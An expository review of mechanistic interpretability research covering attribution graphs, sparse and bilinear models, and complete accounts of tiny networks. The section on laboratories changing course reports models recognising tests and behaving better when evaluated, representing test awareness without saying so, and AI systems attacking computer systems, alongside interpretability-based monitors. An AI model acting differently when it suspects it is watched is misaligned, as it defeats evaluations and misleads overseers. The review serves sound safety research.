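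The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's absence can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues discovered this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person named Michael Batkin. The graph for Michael Jordan alone would not show the suppressed features.

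Each graph covers a single prompt, and the results may not carry over to other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features.

In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are therefore successes selected from many more attempts.

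### Connections that do no work

The transcoder's weights are the same on every prompt, so in principle researchers could use them to explain a behaviour across prompts. For two features connected through the residual stream, the *virtual weight* V is the product d·e, summed over the layers to which the first feature writes. But this product is nonzero unless the two directions are exactly at right angles, so nearly all of the millions of features appear to be connected.

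Many of these connections are interference, like the useless weights in the toy model of Olah, Turner and Conerly. If two features are never active on the same text, the weight between them has no effect, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features unrelated to games.

They tried adjusting each weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

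adjusted weight = V × average(aₛaₜ) / average(aₜ)

A virtual weight of 5 between features that never occur together becomes 0. A weight of 0.1 becomes 1 if s has an activation of 10 whenever t is active. The adjustment made the connections of the game feature much easier to understand. But the example also shows that the statistics can make a very small weight look important. The adjustment also fails for inhibition. If s always suppresses t completely, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is 0 even though the connection matters a great deal.

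The analysis worked better when restricted to one kind of task. Most connections among features active on two-digit sums made sense. For example, the feature for "say a number ending in 5" receives input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's downstream connections predict whether artificially changing its activation will change the model's behaviour, which is further evidence that the connections contain useful information.

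### A faithful imitation?

All this describes the replacement model, and the original model may compute the same outputs differently. Suppose a network outputs the absolute values of three numbers, and the input (1, 1, 1) is very common in its training data. A faithful transcoder would use three features on this input, one for each number. But a transcoder could instead use a single feature that detects (1, 1, 1) and outputs the whole answer, and the penalty on active features favours this solution. Its outputs would match the network's even though the network contains no such feature. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Anthropic, 2025) examines this failure.

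Ameisen and colleagues checked their transcoders by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Most of their tests of particular circuits were coarser, since they changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

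An attribution graph is more detailed than a diagram of labelled heads, because each arrow has a number that people can calculate and test. But the graph is based on the weights of an imitation of the MLP, and the original MLP's weights don't appear in it.

### Explaining attention, and counting characters

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, adds an explanation of attention to the graphs. The idea follows from the formula for attention scores. If the stream at the current position is a sum of features aᵢdᵢ, and the stream at the position it might attend to is a sum of features bⱼgⱼ, then

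score = sum over all pairs of aᵢbⱼ × dᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)gⱼ

Each term measures how much one pair of features increases or decreases attention. In the sentence about Aunt Sally, we would expect a large term to pair a feature for "Aunt" at the end of the text with a feature at "Sally" indicating that the word follows "Aunt". This fills a gap in the explanation but makes it much longer. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for every pair of positions. The pattern may also be spread across several heads, so that no single head shows all of it.

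Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, found a case in which geometry gives a shorter explanation than a list of features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Individual features are active for overlapping ranges of the count, much as each curve detector is active for a range of orientations. Together, the features trace a curve in a space of a few dimensions, and the position along this curve represents the count.

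Attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version, let a count of n be a point on a circle at an angle of 3n degrees, and let a width of L be a point at 3L degrees. If a head's query–key product rotates the count by 15 degrees and multiplies the two points together, the score is

cos(3n + 15 − 3L)

The head responds most strongly when L − n = 5, meaning that five characters remain. A cosine is nearly flat around its peak, so the head responds almost as strongly when six remain. Heads with different rotations peak at different distances, and later layers can combine their outputs into a more precise estimate.

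This is closer to a weight-level account than most attribution graphs are, because the rotation is a property of the head's matrices and explains what they do for every count. It also suggests that feature graphs can make a simple computation look complicated. A graph with separate features for counts around 30, 40 and 50 has many connections, and one rotation accounts for all of them. But Gurnee and colleagues had to study a single, very regular task in detail to find that rotation.

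### Returning to neurons

In 2026, several researchers questioned whether language models need learned features at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the curve circuits and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew some of the original evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* had described a car feature in InceptionV1 that spreads over several dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata argues that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, so the network wasn't storing it there. Cammarata also found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

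*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations on each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one main role in the circuits they belonged to. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though random text makes this fairly easy. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing a neuron.

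A neuron can also have several meanings without causing much confusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe one that promotes the word "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. This result is more hopeful than Google DeepMind's on athletes' sports, although it doesn't explain how the weights combine a first name and a surname.

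If these findings hold up, they remove one of the main objections to attribution graphs, because a graph made of neurons describes parts the model has. Cammarata calls the broader claim a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single role. Neurons also don't help explain why attention heads attend where they do.

### Two laboratories change course

Shortly after the first attribution graphs appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent breakthroughs had shown that the field was on the right track and had a real chance of success. The two best-known industrial teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely.

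In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, with measurable tasks to show whether a method helps. Earlier that year, the team had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Nanda had also explained, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), that he no longer believed interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable.

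The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represents being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did this without finding a circuit. However, the 8 per cent figure is reliable only if the direction represents awareness of tests and little else, which a mechanistic explanation could help check.

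*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, broadly supports it but objects that it gives researchers no way to notice when a measurable task no longer reflects the goal it stands for. Other critics argue that choosing projects by their expected benefits discourages fundamental discoveries, whose uses are almost impossible to predict. Supporters reply that most progress comes from practical work. Some researchers still defend complete understanding as a goal, partly because of results in very small networks.

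Anthropic described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its focus partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partly because safety work has become more urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems, and developers need to find out why.

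An overview of attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, is more favourable to the existing tools. It argues that they are imperfect but already good enough to answer many important questions, and that researchers should use them more instead of mainly trying to build better ones. This argument is also pragmatic, but it keeps circuits as part of the research.

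Anthropic's team has had more success translating activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in ordinary language and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented that it was being tested without mentioning it. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) improves a different tool, which lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

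Lindsey reports that Anthropic's monitors for deployed models are now based on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools describe what an activation represents, which may be all a monitor needs. Explaining why a model attacked a computer system also requires knowing what produced the activation, which a description in words doesn't provide.

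## Training networks whose individual weights can be read

Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so researchers who want to explain the weights have to untangle them afterwards. Some have instead changed the training or the architecture to make the weights easier to read. In small models built this way, they have traced a few behaviours from one weight to the next, but these are not the models people use.

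### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers much like GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with ordinary matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

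A neuron with thousands of connections can easily take part in many unrelated computations. When each neuron has only a few, spreading one concept over several neurons uses up connections needed elsewhere, so training tends to keep concepts apart. Leo Gao says in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the big advantage of weight sparsity is that it clearly rules out interference weights, the useless connections that superposition creates.

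Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. The parts were single neurons, single entries of a head's query, key or value vectors, and single places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The target loss was 0.15, which means the right continuation typically gets a probability of about 86 per cent.

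The size of a circuit here is the number of nonzero weights connecting its parts. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted Python code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One of the sparse models chooses the matching closing mark with two neurons and one attention head. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 weights, few enough to draw in full.

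The first MLP layer produces two signals from the representations of the opening quotation marks. The first is positive at either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, and its query is nearly constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, whichever kind it is, and copies its type to the end of the string.

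Here is a version with invented weights and slightly simplified wiring. Let d be 1 at an opening double mark, let s be 1 at an opening single mark, and let both be 0 at all other tokens:

n₁ = ReLU(d), n₂ = ReLU(s)

detector = n₁ + n₂, type = n₁ − n₂

attention score = 5 × detector

output = 2 × (average of type, weighted by attention)

A positive output favours a closing double mark, and a negative output favours a single one. Suppose a single mark opens the string and nine other tokens follow. The mark has a score of 5 and the others have 0, so it gets 94 per cent of the attention. The output is 2 × 0.94 × (−1), or about −1.9, and the model correctly chooses a single mark.

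We can also predict what an edit would do. If we change the type signal to n₁ + n₂, the model will close every string with a double mark. If we remove n₂ from the detector, the head can no longer find single marks and attends equally to all ten tokens. The output then shrinks to −0.2, so the model still chooses the correct mark, but only narrowly. *Zoom In* asked for predictions of this kind, and we could not have made them from the label "this head copies the type of quotation mark".

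Gao and colleagues checked the claim about the query on ordinary code as well as on the task. Holding the query constant everywhere raised the model's loss less than a fifth as much as removing it did. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand the circuit by following its weights, without first choosing a task.

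### Counting brackets

Their circuit for brackets is less tidy but gave them a better test. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or two if it is inside another list. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

The circuit uses an average to count open brackets, so the same number of brackets gives a smaller value in a longer text. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, and the model correctly classifies the list as nested. Among 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05, and the model should wrongly classify the nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the complete model. They could also make the model classify a flat list as nested by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Few of the explanations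 of language models in earlier sections have predicted a previously unknown failure.

But the circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out neurons and channels with another 1,217 connections, which the researchers treated as redundant after some checks. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a string or a set, has 100 connections, and they call it only partly interpretable. They had chosen all three circuits for their apparent simplicity.

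### The price of zeros

Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues eased this tradeoff by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which improved both its predictions and its circuits. But they could not keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described this problem as unsolved.

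Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that modern chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for solid blocks can do about 16 times as much arithmetic per second as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

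### A readable circuit can still be wrong

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on short English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked easy to interpret, but some circuits did not describe what the model was doing.

Drori tested the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, even though there was no reason to expect the model to contain one. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 parts.

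Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name, or by producing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The complete model was right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

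Removing parts changes the input to the parts that remain, so a neuron can take on a new role in the pruned model, and Drori found several that did. Drori replaced removed activations with zeros instead of averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. One commenter suggested removing randomly chosen sets of parts, or sets chosen by an opponent, so that the errors can't conveniently cancel out.

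Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. The problem is least serious for a circuit like the one for quotation marks, because a reader can also inspect the 32 connections that the explanation leaves out, which is much harder with 1,500 connections.

### When does a single weight matter?

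*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time, without choosing a task, to see whether a short description can capture when each weight matters across all kinds of text.

The researchers set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model reads these places and proposes up to 100 descriptions, each written as a small program, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a description, they run the model twice more. In the first run, the weight is zero except where the description is true. In the second, it is zero except where the description is false. Each score is the share of the damage that this repairs:

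recovery = share repaired by restoring the weight where the description is true

inverse = share repaired by restoring the weight where the description is false

Suppose the model's loss is 2.3400 with the weight and 2.3410 without it. Restoring the weight only where the description is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, so recovery is 90 per cent. Restoring it only where the description is false lowers the loss to 2.3409, so the inverse is 10 per cent. A description passes if recovery is at least 75 per cent, the inverse is at most 25 per cent, and it is true of no more than half the text. A random description that is true of 40 per cent of the text would fail, with a recovery of about 40 per cent and an inverse of about 60 per cent.

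With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will pass by luck, so the researchers tested them again on new text. A later version of the study added a stricter requirement, that the score be reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get, whichever sample of text they used. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Weights | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model of Python code | Sparse | 15% |
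| Drori's model of short stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's model of short stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, trained on general text | Dense | 0.4% |

The study also reports figures that are higher than the shares in the table because they don't require a weight to pass the strictest test. Its first version gave 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, and the summary of the later version gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models. The absolute numbers also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions. The order of the four models is more reliable, since it stayed the same in every variation.

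One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers. The label "detects digits" doesn't capture the differences among its nine input weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, no description of the current token worked, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the descriptions could also refer to the previous eight tokens, one scored 83 per cent.

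This kind of description covers when a weight matters, but not how it works. The same description would fit both versions of neuron Q in the earlier toy network. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

### Replacing the nonlinearity with multiplication

Even in a sparse model, each neuron's nonlinearity makes the effect of its weights depend on the input. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) follows Lee Sharkey's 2023 suggestion to study bilinear layers, which avoid this problem. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) presents an earlier version of the idea.

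Many current language models use *gated* MLP layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the two. A *bilinear* layer omits the function, so neuron a simply outputs (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x). If we choose an output direction u, such as the direction for a particular answer, the layer's output along it is

u₁(w₁·x)(v₁·x) + u₂(w₂·x)(v₂·x) + … = xᵀQx

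where Q is a symmetric matrix that we can calculate from the weights. Like any symmetric matrix, Q has eigenvectors e at right angles to each other, with eigenvalues λ, so

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

This formula gives the layer's exact output for every input, and a ReLU layer has no such formula. Each term measures how far the input lies along one direction, whether forward or backward, and adds to the output or subtracts from it.

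Take a single neuron that outputs x₁x₂. For inputs of 0 and 1, it detects when both are on, as Q did in the toy network. Its matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), with eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only one input is on, the two terms cancel. If both are on, the second term is 0 and the first is 1.

Pearce and colleagues found nearly this pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. One output feature makes positive words more likely when a negation such as "not" occurs together with features that promote words such as "bad". Its matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Either input alone contributes about equally to both terms, which nearly cancel because they have opposite signs, but the two inputs together produce a strong response. The two terms capture much but not all of the feature's actual activation, with a correlation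 of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand.

They had clearer results with images. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and the main eigenvectors showed recognisable strokes, such as the horizontal bar at the top of a 5. Keeping only a handful of the eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. In a network trained without precautions against overfitting, the eigenvectors showed that the network relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers used this to design a pattern of edge pixels that made the network misread digits, working from the weights alone.

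Models with bilinear layers are far more efficient to train than models with sparse weights. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear models predict text as well as ordinary gated models after the same training time, and slightly worse after the same amount of data. But the method explains only MLP layers, and it requires choosing output directions first. Deep inside a language model, those directions came from sparse autoencoders, which depend on activations. In larger models, two eigenvectors approximated most such features with a correlation above 0.75, measured only where the feature was active.

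Later researchers have used related mathematics for other purposes. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) proposes a way to compare networks, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses bilinear layers to study activations.

### Does a readable model explain the others?

A sparse model's weights explain how that model works, but they may not explain why Claude or GPT-2 does something. Those models have different weights, and a dense network may do the same task in another way. Networks trained on modular addition show that how a network does a task can change a lot with its architecture.

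One way around the difficulty is to use the readable model itself. Sparse transformers take too much compute for this, and Leo Gao describes having to train a special model as a downside that the team accepts in exchange for very clean circuits. The approach is more realistic for bilinear layers, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use gated layers with a nonlinear function, so anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch.

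Another reply is that sparse and dense models may solve problems in similar ways, so researchers could use the circuits found in one to decide what to look for in the other. Long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability, as one would expect from the bracket circuit. Sparse and dense models also tend to have trouble predicting the same tokens, with about as much agreement as two dense models trained from different random starts. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

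Gao and colleagues looked for a more direct connection by training a sparse model together with *bridges* to an existing dense one. At each layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The sparse model is trained so that a run can start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with good predictions. In a four-layer example, they took a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark to "single". Translating this change and applying it to the dense model made that model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

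The bridges show that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a direction that researchers can find through the sparse model, but not that the dense weights compute it in the same way. A sparse model with bridges imitates the dense model, so, as with the transcoders behind attribution graphs, it may reach the same result by a different computation. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

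In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) studied a model with ordinary weights in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once, which makes most neurons easy to interpret. To see what happens to these neurons' roles in a dense layer, they trained one with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse ones, and its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with an average of theirs, compared with 0.15 by chance. This is what we would expect if dense networks are compressed versions of sparse ones. But the dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one, so the experiment can't show that dense models trained on text contain a hidden sparse model.

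OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Yan, Huang and colleagues tried this in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). They approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few entries and writes to a few others. When they replaced a single matrix this way, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, they needed fewer connections to reproduce a behaviour than with transcoders.

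Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder because the errors added up. Training the remaining weights further on text lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, using over 100 times as much text. However, the extra training optimized for predicting text rather than matching GPT-2, so the resulting model may no longer compute its predictions the way GPT-2 does. About a third of the weights were still nonzero, far more than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

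Fewer connections don't guarantee a readable unit either. Yan and colleagues inspected six units in a circuit that compares numbers. Judging by the text that activated each unit, four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn against assuming that every unit has one meaning or works independently.

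## Complete accounts of very small networks

None of the explanations so far came with a rule for deciding when it was finished. Researchers mostly stopped when a circuit looked clear or its score seemed high enough. A *complete account* of a network would let someone work out from the weights how well it performs over a whole range of inputs, leaving nothing important to find out by running it. To measure how complete an account is, researchers have either estimated the network's accuracy from its weights and checked how close the estimate came, or proved from the weights that the accuracy can't be below a certain level. Both have turned out to be hard even for networks thousands of times smaller than GPT-2.

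### Explanations as estimates

The estimates are the basis for *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, released the networks during the debate that followed Google DeepMind's turn away from complete explanations.

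For the Alignment Research Center, explaining why a network does well means producing a *mechanistic estimate* of its accuracy, derived from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its outputs. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a case like this one. A network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Estimating from the sample would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimate may count only the 100 known outputs and keep 0 for the rest, which gives 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until someone finds a reason in the weights to expect 1 from the other inputs too.

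Crude mechanistic estimates are easy to make. If a network chooses among ten answers, we can estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent without examining the network. The center therefore grades estimates in two ways. The more practical way is to compare an estimate's error with the error of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The center conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling, given the right information about the network's structure. It calls this the *matching sampling principle*.

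The stricter one is *surprise accounting*, which the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) sets out. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts how often something in the explanation held by coincidence. For example, we might want to explain why a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

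| What we notice | Bits for noticing it | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| The last gate is an OR, and its two inputs are always opposites | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Of the 23 bits, 1 comes from the last gate, 15 from the pattern of NOT gates, and 7 from one half of the circuit having an OR wherever the other half has an AND. Together these make one half the negation of the other, so for any input, one of the two is true.

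By this standard, people fully understand a network when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. If about one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would perform as well, training supplied about 40 bits. An explanation with a much higher total surprise probably treats several effects of one cause as separate coincidences.

### Ten parameters

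The smallest network that the Alignment Research Center analyses in detail takes two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and must identify the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. The network is *recurrent*, so it applies the same weights at every step and carries its activations over to the next. It has two neurons, u and v, with two input weights, four weights between the neurons and four output weights. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, it makes about one mistake in 13,000.

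We can multiply all the weights into a neuron by a positive number c and divide all the weights out of it by c without changing what the network does, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). The researchers used this rescaling to set the input weights to +1 for u and −1 for v. In the rescaled network, each neuron's weight on itself is between −1 and 0, and its weight on the other neuron is at least 1.

Here is a version with invented weights of −0.5 and 1.5. After the first number, u = ReLU(x₀) and v = ReLU(−x₀). If x₀ is positive, v is 0, and after the second number

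u = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₀), v = ReLU(1.5x₀ − x₁)

Let the output be D = 2v − 2u, where a positive D means "x₁ is smaller" and a negative D means "x₀ is smaller". Depending on which neurons are on, there are three regions:

| Region | Neurons on | D |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ is below 0.5x₀ | v | 3x₀ − 2x₁ |
| x₁ is between 0.5x₀ and 1.5x₀ | u and v | 4x₀ − 4x₁ |
| x₁ is above 1.5x₀ | u | x₀ − 2x₁ |

D is always positive in the first region and always negative in the third, so the network is right in both. All the close cases are in the middle region, where the network is right because the two coefficients are equal. Negative values of x₀ give three more regions of the same kind.

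The researchers proved that any network with these signs and sizes has six regions arranged like this. In the trained network, the two coefficients in each middle region agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, instead of exactly where x₁ = x₀. The angle between these two lines is about half that, 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one such sliver for positive x₀ and one for negative x₀, and pairs drawn from a bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction, so

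error rate ≈ (2/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. Estimating it as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits: 10 for the signs of the weights, 4 for whether each weight between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1, 4 for which coefficient is larger in each of the easy regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each. The total is arguably 36, since the comparisons in the easy regions follow from the sizes of the weights. Nobody has measured how many bits of optimization training supplied, but the center considers 40 plausible because training probably had to produce the two near-equalities. On that basis, it counts the network as fully understood.

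The account also lets us predict what edits will do. If we change the 1.5 in the formula for v to 1.6, D in the middle region becomes 4.2x₀ − 4x₁. The network will then be wrong whenever x₀ is positive and x₁ is up to 5 per cent larger, which happens in about 0.4 per cent of pairs. If we instead replace every 0.5 and 1.5 with 1, we get u = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and v = ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the network never makes a mistake.

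### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. It already has too many regions for a list of them to count as an explanation. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten the list, so that one check could replace several. Their estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they "more-or-less" understand the network fully, though they are less sure than they were about the first one. They also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

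The one after that has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and does the same for ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one by one would now cost far more bits than the weights themselves contain. The researchers looked for interpretable neurons instead. After rescaling, four of them approximately follow these rules, where x is the latest number and the values on the right come from the previous step:

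n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

Here is what they do with the numbers 3, 5 and 1, starting from zero:

| Latest number | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum of n₂ and n₄ is always the largest number so far, or zero if none has been positive. Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number is below that maximum. Neuron 6 does the same, but with a maximum that leaves out the number just before the latest. In the last row, the two neurons differ by 2 because leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum from 5 to 3. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The new maximum is then the second-largest number, which is the one the network needs to locate. Neuron 1 similarly leaves out the number two places before the latest.

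The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand. It uses 22 neurons to compute all ten of these leave-one-out maximums and gets 99 per cent of cases right, more than the trained network does.

The researchers still consider their explanation incomplete. The neurons they decoded have few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. Most neurons in the trained network also have no known counterpart in the hand-built one, so, as with the curve detectors, the hand-built network's success doesn't show that the trained one works the same way. The rules above are approximate, and the researchers can't derive the figure of 95.3 per cent because they haven't worked out how the errors add up in neurons that depend on several others. They posed matching sampling on this network as an open challenge, and they think doing so would be a major breakthrough.

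Several readers worked on it. One found that a simple formula closely fits the input that four of the neurons receive from the previous step. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. This reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce that pattern and had not studied ten of the other neurons.

Martin Keane found that ablating almost any neuron badly hurt the network's accuracy. When Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, which suggests that the other eight numbers cause the mistakes. The activations trace a spiral over the steps, and the output weights convert the angle into a number's position. A signal about a quarter as large distinguishes cases where the largest number comes before the second-largest from cases where it comes after.

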